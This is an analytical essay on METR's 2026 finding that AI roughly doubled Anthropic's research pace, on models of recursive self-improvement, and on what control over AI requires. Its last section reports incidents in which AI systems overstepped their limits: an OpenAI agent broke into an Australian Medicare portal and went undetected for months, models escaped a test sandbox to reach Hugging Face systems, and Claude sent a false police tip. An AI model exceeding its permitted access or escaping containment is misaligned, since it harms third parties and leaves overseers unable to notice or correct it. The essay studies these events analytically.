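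## METR's 2026 assessment of faster AI research at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Within days, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier, although Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

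### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that they saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models. METR also learned the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

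METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The company therefore had reasons to appear both fast and careful, so it's hard to guess the direction of any bias in the data it supplied.

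Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose where a redaction mattered. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since competitors would want to know how Anthropic got faster. But METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

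Later assessments may have the same limitation. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to its internal tools, but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### Measuring a change of slope

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI builds the original by fitting Ho and colleagues' S-curve formula to many models' benchmark scores at once. The fit finds the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark that best reproduce the known scores. Analysts can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. Todd says Anthropic's version probably uses a larger set of internal benchmarks.

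Let $y$ be a model's score on the index and $t$ its date. The simplest way to look for a change of slope at date $t_0$ is to fit

$$y=a+bt+c\,\max(0,\;t-t_0).$$

The score rises by $b$ a year before $t_0$ and by $b+c$ a year afterwards, so progress becomes $1+c/b$ times as fast. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The forum thread *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025.

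A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so analysts need a way to decide whether the bend is real. Epoch AI's April study of four capability measures chose between a straight line and a line with one bend using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. It also tried several smooth curves, in case progress had sped up gradually.

METR's interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. Much of this spread comes from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed.

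A hypothetical example shows why those assumptions matter. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 90% in one year and to 98% in the next. On the usual S-curve, capability grew 0.8 times as much in the second year as in the first. If task difficulty instead follows a Cauchy distribution, which has far more extremely hard tasks, capability grew about four times as much. The same scores can indicate a slowdown or a large acceleration. An index that combines many benchmarks is less sensitive to these assumptions, but they can evidently still move the answer from 1.1 to 2.9.

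When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case, rivals' scores would overstate their models' ability and distort the scale, making 1.4 the less reliable figure.

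Tuning could also make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its own internal benchmarks. But tuning that adds the same number of points to every model's score raises the whole line without changing its slope. It would produce a false acceleration only if it had increased after October 2025, and no public evidence shows whether it did.

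Todd estimates that Mythos Preview advanced Anthropic's index by about six months' worth of progress in 2.2 months. If that was a one-time jump from training a larger model, a trend line that doesn't allow for a jump will be too steep. dprkay refitted the chart with both a jump and a change of slope, and found that progress was 1.63 times as fast after Mythos as before, or 1.69 times if the new slope starts ten weeks after Mythos.

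The newer unreleased models kept improving at the faster rate, so a jump alone doesn't fit the data. dprkay suspects the multiple was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. The error bars on individual models are too large to distinguish 1.6 from 1.9, but both are well above 1.

METR's overall figure of about two reflects both the index and the redacted evidence. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3.

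### Compute, new methods and AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A capability score rises with effective compute, but if training compute grows by the same factor every year, it adds the same amount to the slope before and after October 2025, so it can't explain why the slope increased. METR could check the growth rate directly because it had Anthropic's records of training compute.

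That finding doesn't rule out a one-time jump caused by extra compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus. Training Mythos may therefore have used more compute than Anthropic's trend would predict. If so, progress should slow once compute returns to trend. The newer unreleased models are some evidence against this explanation.

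With compute growth excluded, the remaining possible causes of the acceleration are new training methods, more staff and AI. METR thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If progress was twice as fast as before and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before.

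Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that METR's reasons for attributing the speedup to AI are redacted. The remaining public evidence is mostly interviews, in which Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay counts two researchers who mention hiring among the 11 METR quotes, and a third favours an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted.

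Nostalgebraist, the blogger who criticised Cotra's 2020 report, has offered the best rival explanation, which is that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, about a year later. In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, Nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when its speed also roughly doubled, both in Epoch AI's public index and in Anthropic's version. Nobody credited AI agents for the 2024 acceleration, since the agents of that time weren't good enough.

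This explains the timing well, and METR partly concedes it by giving other factors a large role in late 2025. It also fits Brinsa's point that a slow period before the break may have exaggerated the increase. A single change of training method would give a straight line at the new slope, as it did for OpenAI after 2024, whereas help from AI should grow as the AI improves, so the line should keep getting steeper. The public data are too noisy to show which is happening, so METR's 80% depends on evidence that outsiders can't assess.

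The estimate also covers only one company, and Google reported in October that it had found no significant overall acceleration of its own AI research. It mostly covers one kind of work, because AECI consists largely of well-specified tasks with answers that a program can grade. In METR's other November tests, models still did poorly at designing useful evaluations, so Anthropic's models may not be improving twice as fast at the judgment that research also requires.

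### What forecasters had expected

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. If the true figure is 1.9, the increase was three to six times what Greenblatt expected.

The outcome of that forecast is itself an estimate, so nobody can grade it the way they would grade a forecast of a benchmark score. The top of Greenblatt's range is 1.3, which would not have surprised METR. His forecast could be anywhere from accurate to a large underestimate.

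Anthropic's own statements were closer to METR's figure. Mowshowitz writes that the company estimated an acceleration factor of 1.5 or more in its safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 in its report for a Haiku model. METR's 1.9 was higher mainly because it included more recent internal models. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of the August report was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

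Forecasters who dismissed these statements as company hype therefore did worse than those who took them at face value. Limited access was also partly to blame. Mowshowitz notes that a reasonable person looking only at public models could see steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) counts METR's result as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

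### Why self-reported speedups need care

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect than METR measured. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls in October, staff voted with emoji on how much the company's best internal model sped up their work. The average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An individual's speedup can also differ a lot from the company's, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

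METR has particular reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Between February and June 2025, it ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers thought it had saved them time. They overestimated the time saved by an average of 40 percentage points, according to METR's report on its May 2026 survey. In that survey, METR's own staff reported the smallest benefits from AI of any group, possibly because they remembered the trial.

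AI tools have improved so much since the trial that it is now mainly useful as a warning about self-reports. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The table gives the results from METR's February 2026 update.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
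| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than measured. By then many developers refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost the people who expected AI to help them most. Between 30% and 50% of those who stayed didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take them 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say accurately how long each task took.

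People find AI so useful that it has become hard to test by the most reliable method, which leaves weaker evidence, including company surveys. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it objected that the company's staff survey was too small and its answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

Records of code avoid the problem of faulty memory but measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's July 2026 note estimated what it would imply for research as a whole. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and code and other work contribute to research in a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, the gain is

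$$8^{0.5}\approx 2.8.$$

METR's other models also gave values above two, but in all of them METR assumed that the new code was as good and concise as the old. If half of the new code was padding, the same formula gives $4^{0.5}=2$.

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to a much larger figure for the uplift to researchers' labour. If training compute and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before for total progress to double without faster growth in compute. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times. If computing power for experiments matters as much to research as labour does, the labour uplift must be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the guess to about ten times.

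That would mean every Anthropic researcher does everything, from reading to meetings, ten times as fast. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold uplift of this kind very unlikely.

Cotra notes that ten is surprisingly close to the 12 in the Slack polls. The match is weak support for either figure, because the calculation depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with experiments. For an algorithmic speedup of 2.5, the required uplift is about six if labour has an exponent of 0.5, less than four if the exponent is 0.7, and 21 if it is 0.3. The calculation would therefore have been compatible with almost any average the polls were likely to produce.

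## Whether AI-driven acceleration would feed on itself

AI may have roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, but a faster pace can level off or fade. In an intelligence explosion, the pace keeps rising because AI does the research that improves AI. This requires each improvement to produce enough extra research that the next one comes sooner.

### The feedback model

Let $S$ be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power, and let $E$ be all the research effort so far. Economists who study this question usually assume something close to

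$$S=E^{\,r}.$$

The exponent $r$ is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. It is low if ideas quickly get harder to find.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as good then does twice as much research each month. But doubling $S$ means multiplying $E$ by $2^{1/r}$, so every doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the previous one. Each doubling therefore takes

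$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. At $r=0.7$ that is 1.35 times, and progress slows down. At $r=1.5$ it is 0.79 times, and progress speeds up. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First three doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 25 months | 27 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 19 months | 7.2 years |
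| 1.0 | 1.00 | 18 months | 5 years |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 17 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 15 months | 2.2 years |

At $r=1.5$, an endless series of doublings takes only 29 months, after which the formula gives an infinite $S$. Some physical limit would have to slow the growth before then, and the model doesn't specify where that limit lies.

### Published estimates of r

The usual way to estimate $r$ is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, has efficiency growing 2.51-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies growing 2.36-fold, which gives

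$$r=\frac{\ln 2.51}{\ln 2.36}\approx 1.07.$$

Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by the AI researcher Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Ho and Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
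| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the five ranges for $r$ include 1, so they don't establish whether progress would speed up or slow down. In the table of doublings, the tenth doubling takes a year if $r$ is 0.9 and less than three and a half months if $r$ is 1.1.

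Ho and Whitfill stress that the data behind the estimates are poor. Staff numbers include people who do no research. The growth rate of efficiency is even less certain, and errors in that same input made Cotra's 2020 forecast inaccurate. If Tadepalli's staffing figure is right, $r$ is 0.75 using the 1.9-fold annual efficiency gain that Patel and Han found in small experiments, and 1.6 using Dario Amodei's guess of a fourfold annual gain.

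Companies found their past efficiency gains while their training runs were growing, and some of those gains work only in large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which better algorithms do nothing until the company has enough training compute to use them. If real progress is at all like this, historical values of $r$ are too high for a model that holds computing power fixed, and better data of the same kind wouldn't correct them.

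Before 2026, Davidson and Daniel Eth put $r$ between 1 and 4. Because of METR's report, Davidson now considers an explosion moderately more likely, but still far from inevitable. Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree less than their reputations suggest. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

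### How Cotra gets from two to ten

The feedback model requires an estimate of how much research AI is doing, such as Cotra's tenfold labour uplift. Each step in deriving that figure depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

The first assumption is that training compute kept growing at its usual rate, so better algorithms caused all the acceleration. If algorithms normally supply a share $a$ of progress, they must improve $1+1/a$ times as fast as usual to double the overall rate of progress. This multiple is three if $a$ is a half and 2.5 if $a$ is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

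Cotra squares that range to get a labour uplift of four to nine, on the assumption that research effort takes the Cobb-Douglas form

$$\text{research effort}=\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{experiment compute}}.$$

and that AI hasn't given researchers more chips.

The last step, up to ten, accounts for easy ideas running out sooner. It is a guess, but Tadepalli's growth rate allows a rough check. Suppose algorithms have improved 2.5 times as fast as usual for three months. That uses up an extra four and a half months' worth of ideas, and at the usual growth rate of research input, that requires about 1.4 times as much effort. Labour has to supply all of the increase, so the required uplift rises from 6.25 to about 12. After six months at that speed, it would be 23. Ten is reasonable if AI has been driving the acceleration for two or three months, but too low if it has been doing so for six.

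The calculation also attributes nearly all of the speedup to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.7. If that is right and $a$ is a half, the required uplift is just under six before the adjustment for harder ideas. Cotra describes the figure of ten as very uncertain.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A large uplift today doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. In the model with $r=0.7$, a company that suddenly got ten times as much research labour would speed up dramatically and then gradually slow down.

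### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test ideas by training models. If AI could propose a thousand times as many ideas but a company had no more chips, most of the ideas would wait to be tested. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily extra research labour can replace experiments. If $\sigma$ is below 1, even unlimited labour can produce only a limited amount of research with a fixed number of chips.

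*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power got much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which means that labour and computing power substitute easily and limited computing power wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

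But experiments have to get larger as the largest models grow. When Whitfill and Wu measured how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

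Neither result deserves much weight. Both come from the same 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The estimates still hold if the true ratio was some other constant, but the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

The evidence from Anthropic is more recent and points against the most severe version of the objection. Davidson argues that a doubled pace rules out strong compute bottlenecks but not ones that take effect later. Suppose labour and compute matter equally at the start. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, which is at the bottom of the range Cotra needs. If $\sigma$ is 0.7, it could raise research effort at most fivefold. A tenfold labour uplift would then multiply research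 effort by 2.4, compared with 3.2 under Cotra's assumption that $\sigma$ is 1. METR's data are not enough to distinguish these two cases. A hundredfold uplift would multiply research effort by 3.7 if $\sigma$ is 0.7 and by 10 if it is 1.

According to Mowshowitz, METR has also found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far. But Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout, so nobody has observed what happens when that growth stops.

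If research effort grows only with the square root of AI labour, as Cotra's arithmetic assumes, each doubling of software takes $2^{1/r-1/2}$ times as long as the last. Progress on fixed chips then accelerates only if $r$ is above 2, which is higher than any central estimate in the table. The same assumption makes today's labour uplift look large, so accepting Cotra's arithmetic is in tension with expecting a runaway.

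The best reply is that better software allows more AI researchers to run and also makes each one more capable, so that it chooses better experiments. If doubling $S$ quadrupled the value of AI's labour, the square root would cancel out and the threshold would return to 1. Davidson thinks recent evidence suggests this effect is strong, because a moderate rise in measured capability seems to have brought a large rise in research labour.

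### Tasks that AI can't do

Suppose AI does 90% of research work instantly and people do the other 10% at their old speed. If every task is essential, research can go at most ten times as fast as before.

Tasks can partly replace each other, which raises the limit. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, research by a fixed human staff can speed up by at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)},$$

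where $\sigma$ now measures substitution between tasks. With 90% automated, the limit is ten if $\sigma$ is zero and about 370 at Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61. An explosion in this model has two requirements. AI has to become efficient fast enough at the tasks it already does, and it has to take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Tadepalli measures AI's takeover of tasks with METR's time horizon and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. By this measure the requirement is easy to meet, since it fails only if the horizon takes longer than about 15 months to double. The efficiency requirement is less clearly met. Both requirements held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns against reading that as a probability. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in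 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's model is weakest in assuming that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. METR's own November tests found AI much worse at tasks that need judgment, and OpenAI's records show large differences between kinds of work. A few short tasks that AI keeps failing could hold up research for longer than the model allows.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used Anthropic's code output to test whether researchers' other work is already a bottleneck. If coding used to take half of their time, and code was useless without a matching amount of other work, code output could at most have doubled, but it rose eightfold. Kwa also found that this rise implies total output about 2.8 times as high as before, and that this estimate hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. For instance, if code is a poor substitute and AI made coding 23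 times as fast, researchers would spend 17% of their time on code, and their total output would still be about 2.7 times as high.

Kwa's argument is convincing only if the extra code was worth writing, and Kwa himself notes that AI makes it easy to produce barely useful code. One software developer who replied said that good product ideas were now the main bottleneck, and that AI helped test them but didn't make them more frequent.

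In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) applies a similar objection to AI research. Lambert expects AI to surpass people at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years. That would make experiments much easier, but Lambert doesn't think it would make the resulting models dramatically different in nature.

There is some evidence that AI is also improving at choosing research directions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But picking the better of two next steps is probably easier than deciding what is worth studying, and models failed METR's test of designing useful evaluations.

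Partial automation could also produce a temporary burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training has two necessary parts and AI can improve only one. If the parts cost the same, making one free doubles overall efficiency, and any further progress has to come from the other. A year of doubled progress at one company is consistent with such a burst.

### Ideas get harder to find

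Researchers have already removed duplicate text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and data, and those gains can't be repeated. The historical value of $r$ includes the difficulty of finding ideas so far, so running out of such gains is a separate objection only if the difficulty increases faster than it used to. That could happen if AI mainly helps with the kinds of improvement that run out soonest. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

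The best attempt to put the whole loop together comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who ask how much research effort has to rise for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume an $r$ of 1 and estimate that the index rises 6.5 points whenever efficiency grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. The loop sustains itself if

$$1\times x\times 6.5>1,$$

where $x$ is the proportional rise in research effort per point. So $x$ has to exceed about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a model from February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in spring 2026. Since $4^{1/16}\approx1.09$, that is only 9% per point, even though they think the fourfold figure was too high.

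Their paper appeared before METR's report, but the newer figures don't obviously change the result. In staff polls, the reported uplift to labour rose from fourfold in spring to twelvefold in October. If Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points over that period, as METR's trend suggests, the uplift grew by roughly 8% per point. This estimate is crude because the two surveys differed and Anthropic's index may not use quite the same scale as Epoch's. An uplift to labour also overstates the rise in total research effort.

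But the threshold depends on $r$. If $r$ is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill found for language models, the threshold falls from 15% to 8%, which is about what the surveys imply. If $r$ is 0.83, the value from computer chess, it rises to 19%. The same measurements of AI's usefulness can therefore mean that Anthropic is well short of a self-sustaining acceleration or right at the edge of one.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to increase, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also mention a sign in the other direction, OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The starting share was probably tiny, but if total research effort is rising much faster than before, a doubled pace of progress may reflect lower returns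 than it seems to.

### Speed limits outside the laboratory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. They treat inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. They argue that each step has its own speed limit, and that most benefits and risks come only with adoption.

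Safety is one of the limits. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it, which gives hospitals good reason to adopt such tools slowly. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies had to gain experience on real roads without killing people. Organisations also have to change. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned whole buildings around them, nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station.

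Part of the argument applies to AI's abilities as well as its effects. Much of what a skilled employee knows isn't written down, and nobody can learn how a drug or an economic policy affects people without trying it on them. AI can't get this knowledge by doing more research in a data centre.

The usual reply is that the feedback loop depends on adoption by AI companies, which use their own models immediately, and not on adoption by hospitals or factories. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with gains confined to programming, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. Cotra worries that companies might first concentrate on automating AI and chip research, and leave ordinary products until an explosion has made them easy to build.

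So far the evidence fits both views. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were writing most of the company's code. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about most of the economy, but we can infer little about $r$ from that. In a discussion with Cotra, Narayanan said his views would change substantially if AI companies let their systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.

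Slow adoption could still weaken the loop indirectly, because AI companies need money from customers or investors to buy more chips. Politics can also weaken it. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Why past forecast errors don't reveal r

Forecasters' past underestimates of AI don't show that the high estimates of $r$ are probably right. In the model, while research effort grows by a constant factor each year, software does too, whatever the value of $r$. A steady trend is therefore equally compatible with AI-driven acceleration that fades and with acceleration that feeds on itself.

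Faster progress than forecast is also weak evidence that AI-driven acceleration feeds on itself. Scores can beat a forecast because companies bought more chips, hired more people or found a new training method, and forecasters in most contests didn't say how much research they expected. Davidson similarly argues that anyone who accepts that progress at Anthropic sped up must believe some part of the loop is stronger than expected, but that those who doubt AI contributed much should conclude that progress itself got easier. Nearly all the graded forecasts also come from years when people did almost all the research.

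Watching the pace of progress may not show in time whether the acceleration feeds on itself. In the table of doublings, an $r$ of 0.9 and an $r$ of 1.1 differ by less than three months over the first year and a half, and METR would not have been surprised if the recent speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to three times. Direct measurements would be more useful. Tadepalli thinks the most valuable one is how fast efficiency improves in the leading companies' own models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power for experiments or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the chips.

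Even a reliable value of $r$ would describe only the speed of progress, not whether a company can correct its AI or switch it off. A company may have that control even if progress is accelerating, and may lack it even if progress is slow, although faster progress leaves less time to notice the problem.

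## The difference between being surprised and losing control

AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem decades earlier than most researchers had forecast, but nobody lost the ability to correct or stop the system that did it. Earlier, in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. No forecaster would have been surprised that a chatbot could fill in a web form, yet two months passed before anyone detected and reported the tip, which was classed as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

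### What control requires

Chin and colleagues define control as people's ability to set and achieve their goals. They list four requirements for it, including being able to set goals and to change them. For example, a deadlocked parliament can't set goals, and a tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road to the airport can't change a goal and may lose the whole holiday as well as the flight.

People also need to be able to keep observing, deciding and acting. Observation failed on Air France Flight 447, when ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the crew lost control. In 2018 an Uber test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but its software didn't classify her correctly. Even a correct decision can come too late, as when a patient gets the right antibiotic after the infection has spread.

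Control also requires enough possible responses for whatever goes wrong, which the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. Planned responses may also be unavailable when needed. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to rely on France and Italy when an incident happened outside those hours.

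Finally, the people and tools that do parts of the work must have goals compatible with the overall goal. The bank Wells Fargo rewarded employees for the number of accounts their customers opened, and employees allegedly opened fake ones.

One failure can often be described in several of these ways. The space shuttle Challenger broke up because a rubber seal failed in the cold, but NASA launched that morning partly because it was under pressure to fly often. Fixing only the seal would have left that pressure in place.

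This account is broader than the usual definition of loss of control, which concerns only control over the AI system. Chin and colleagues count cases where no AI gains power, such as a court that can't do its work because people have overwhelmed it with AI-generated fake evidence. They also count small, recoverable losses. If only four of the Titanic's compartments had flooded, for example, it could have stayed afloat, and its crew would have lost control of those compartments but not of the ship.

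### Four cases from 2026

The table gives one case for each combination of surprise and control.

| | People kept control | People lost some control |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | AI catches up with the best human forecasters | Claude sends a false tip to a police site |
| **Surprising** | Claude Mythos Preview exploits software flaws | An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal |

AI's progress at forecasting has roughly followed the trend lines. AI forecasting systems answer questions, and anyone can ignore the answers.

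Forecasts missed the jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic still observed it, decided what to do and acted in time. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear. Anthropic noticed the jump before general release and in April gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

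But restricting who can use a model doesn't determine what the model does. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported an incident in its testing of a successor, Claude Mythos 5. The April decision is evidence that Anthropic controlled access to Mythos Preview, but much weaker evidence that it controlled the model's behaviour.

The Medicare breach is harder to classify. It surprised the Australian government, which had no process for such a case. But the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), describes such incidents as "warnings months ago" that had become a reality. Someone who had followed those warnings would move the breach up a row. A clearer surprise came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging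 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts the disclosure.

Neither case in the right-hand column shows that people were unable to stop an AI system. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI and Anthropic could have ended both runs at any moment if they had been watching. They temporarily lost control of a task because they didn't know what was happening. This is very different from an AI resisting shutdown, but a company still has to notice a problem before it can shut the system down.

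### How long it took to notice

The Medicare breach has the best-documented delays, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved some non-public data. The dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

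| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Security staff there see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |

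OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days. It found the breach only by searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs, then took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It sent the news to a public inbox for security tip-offs, which staff check once a day.

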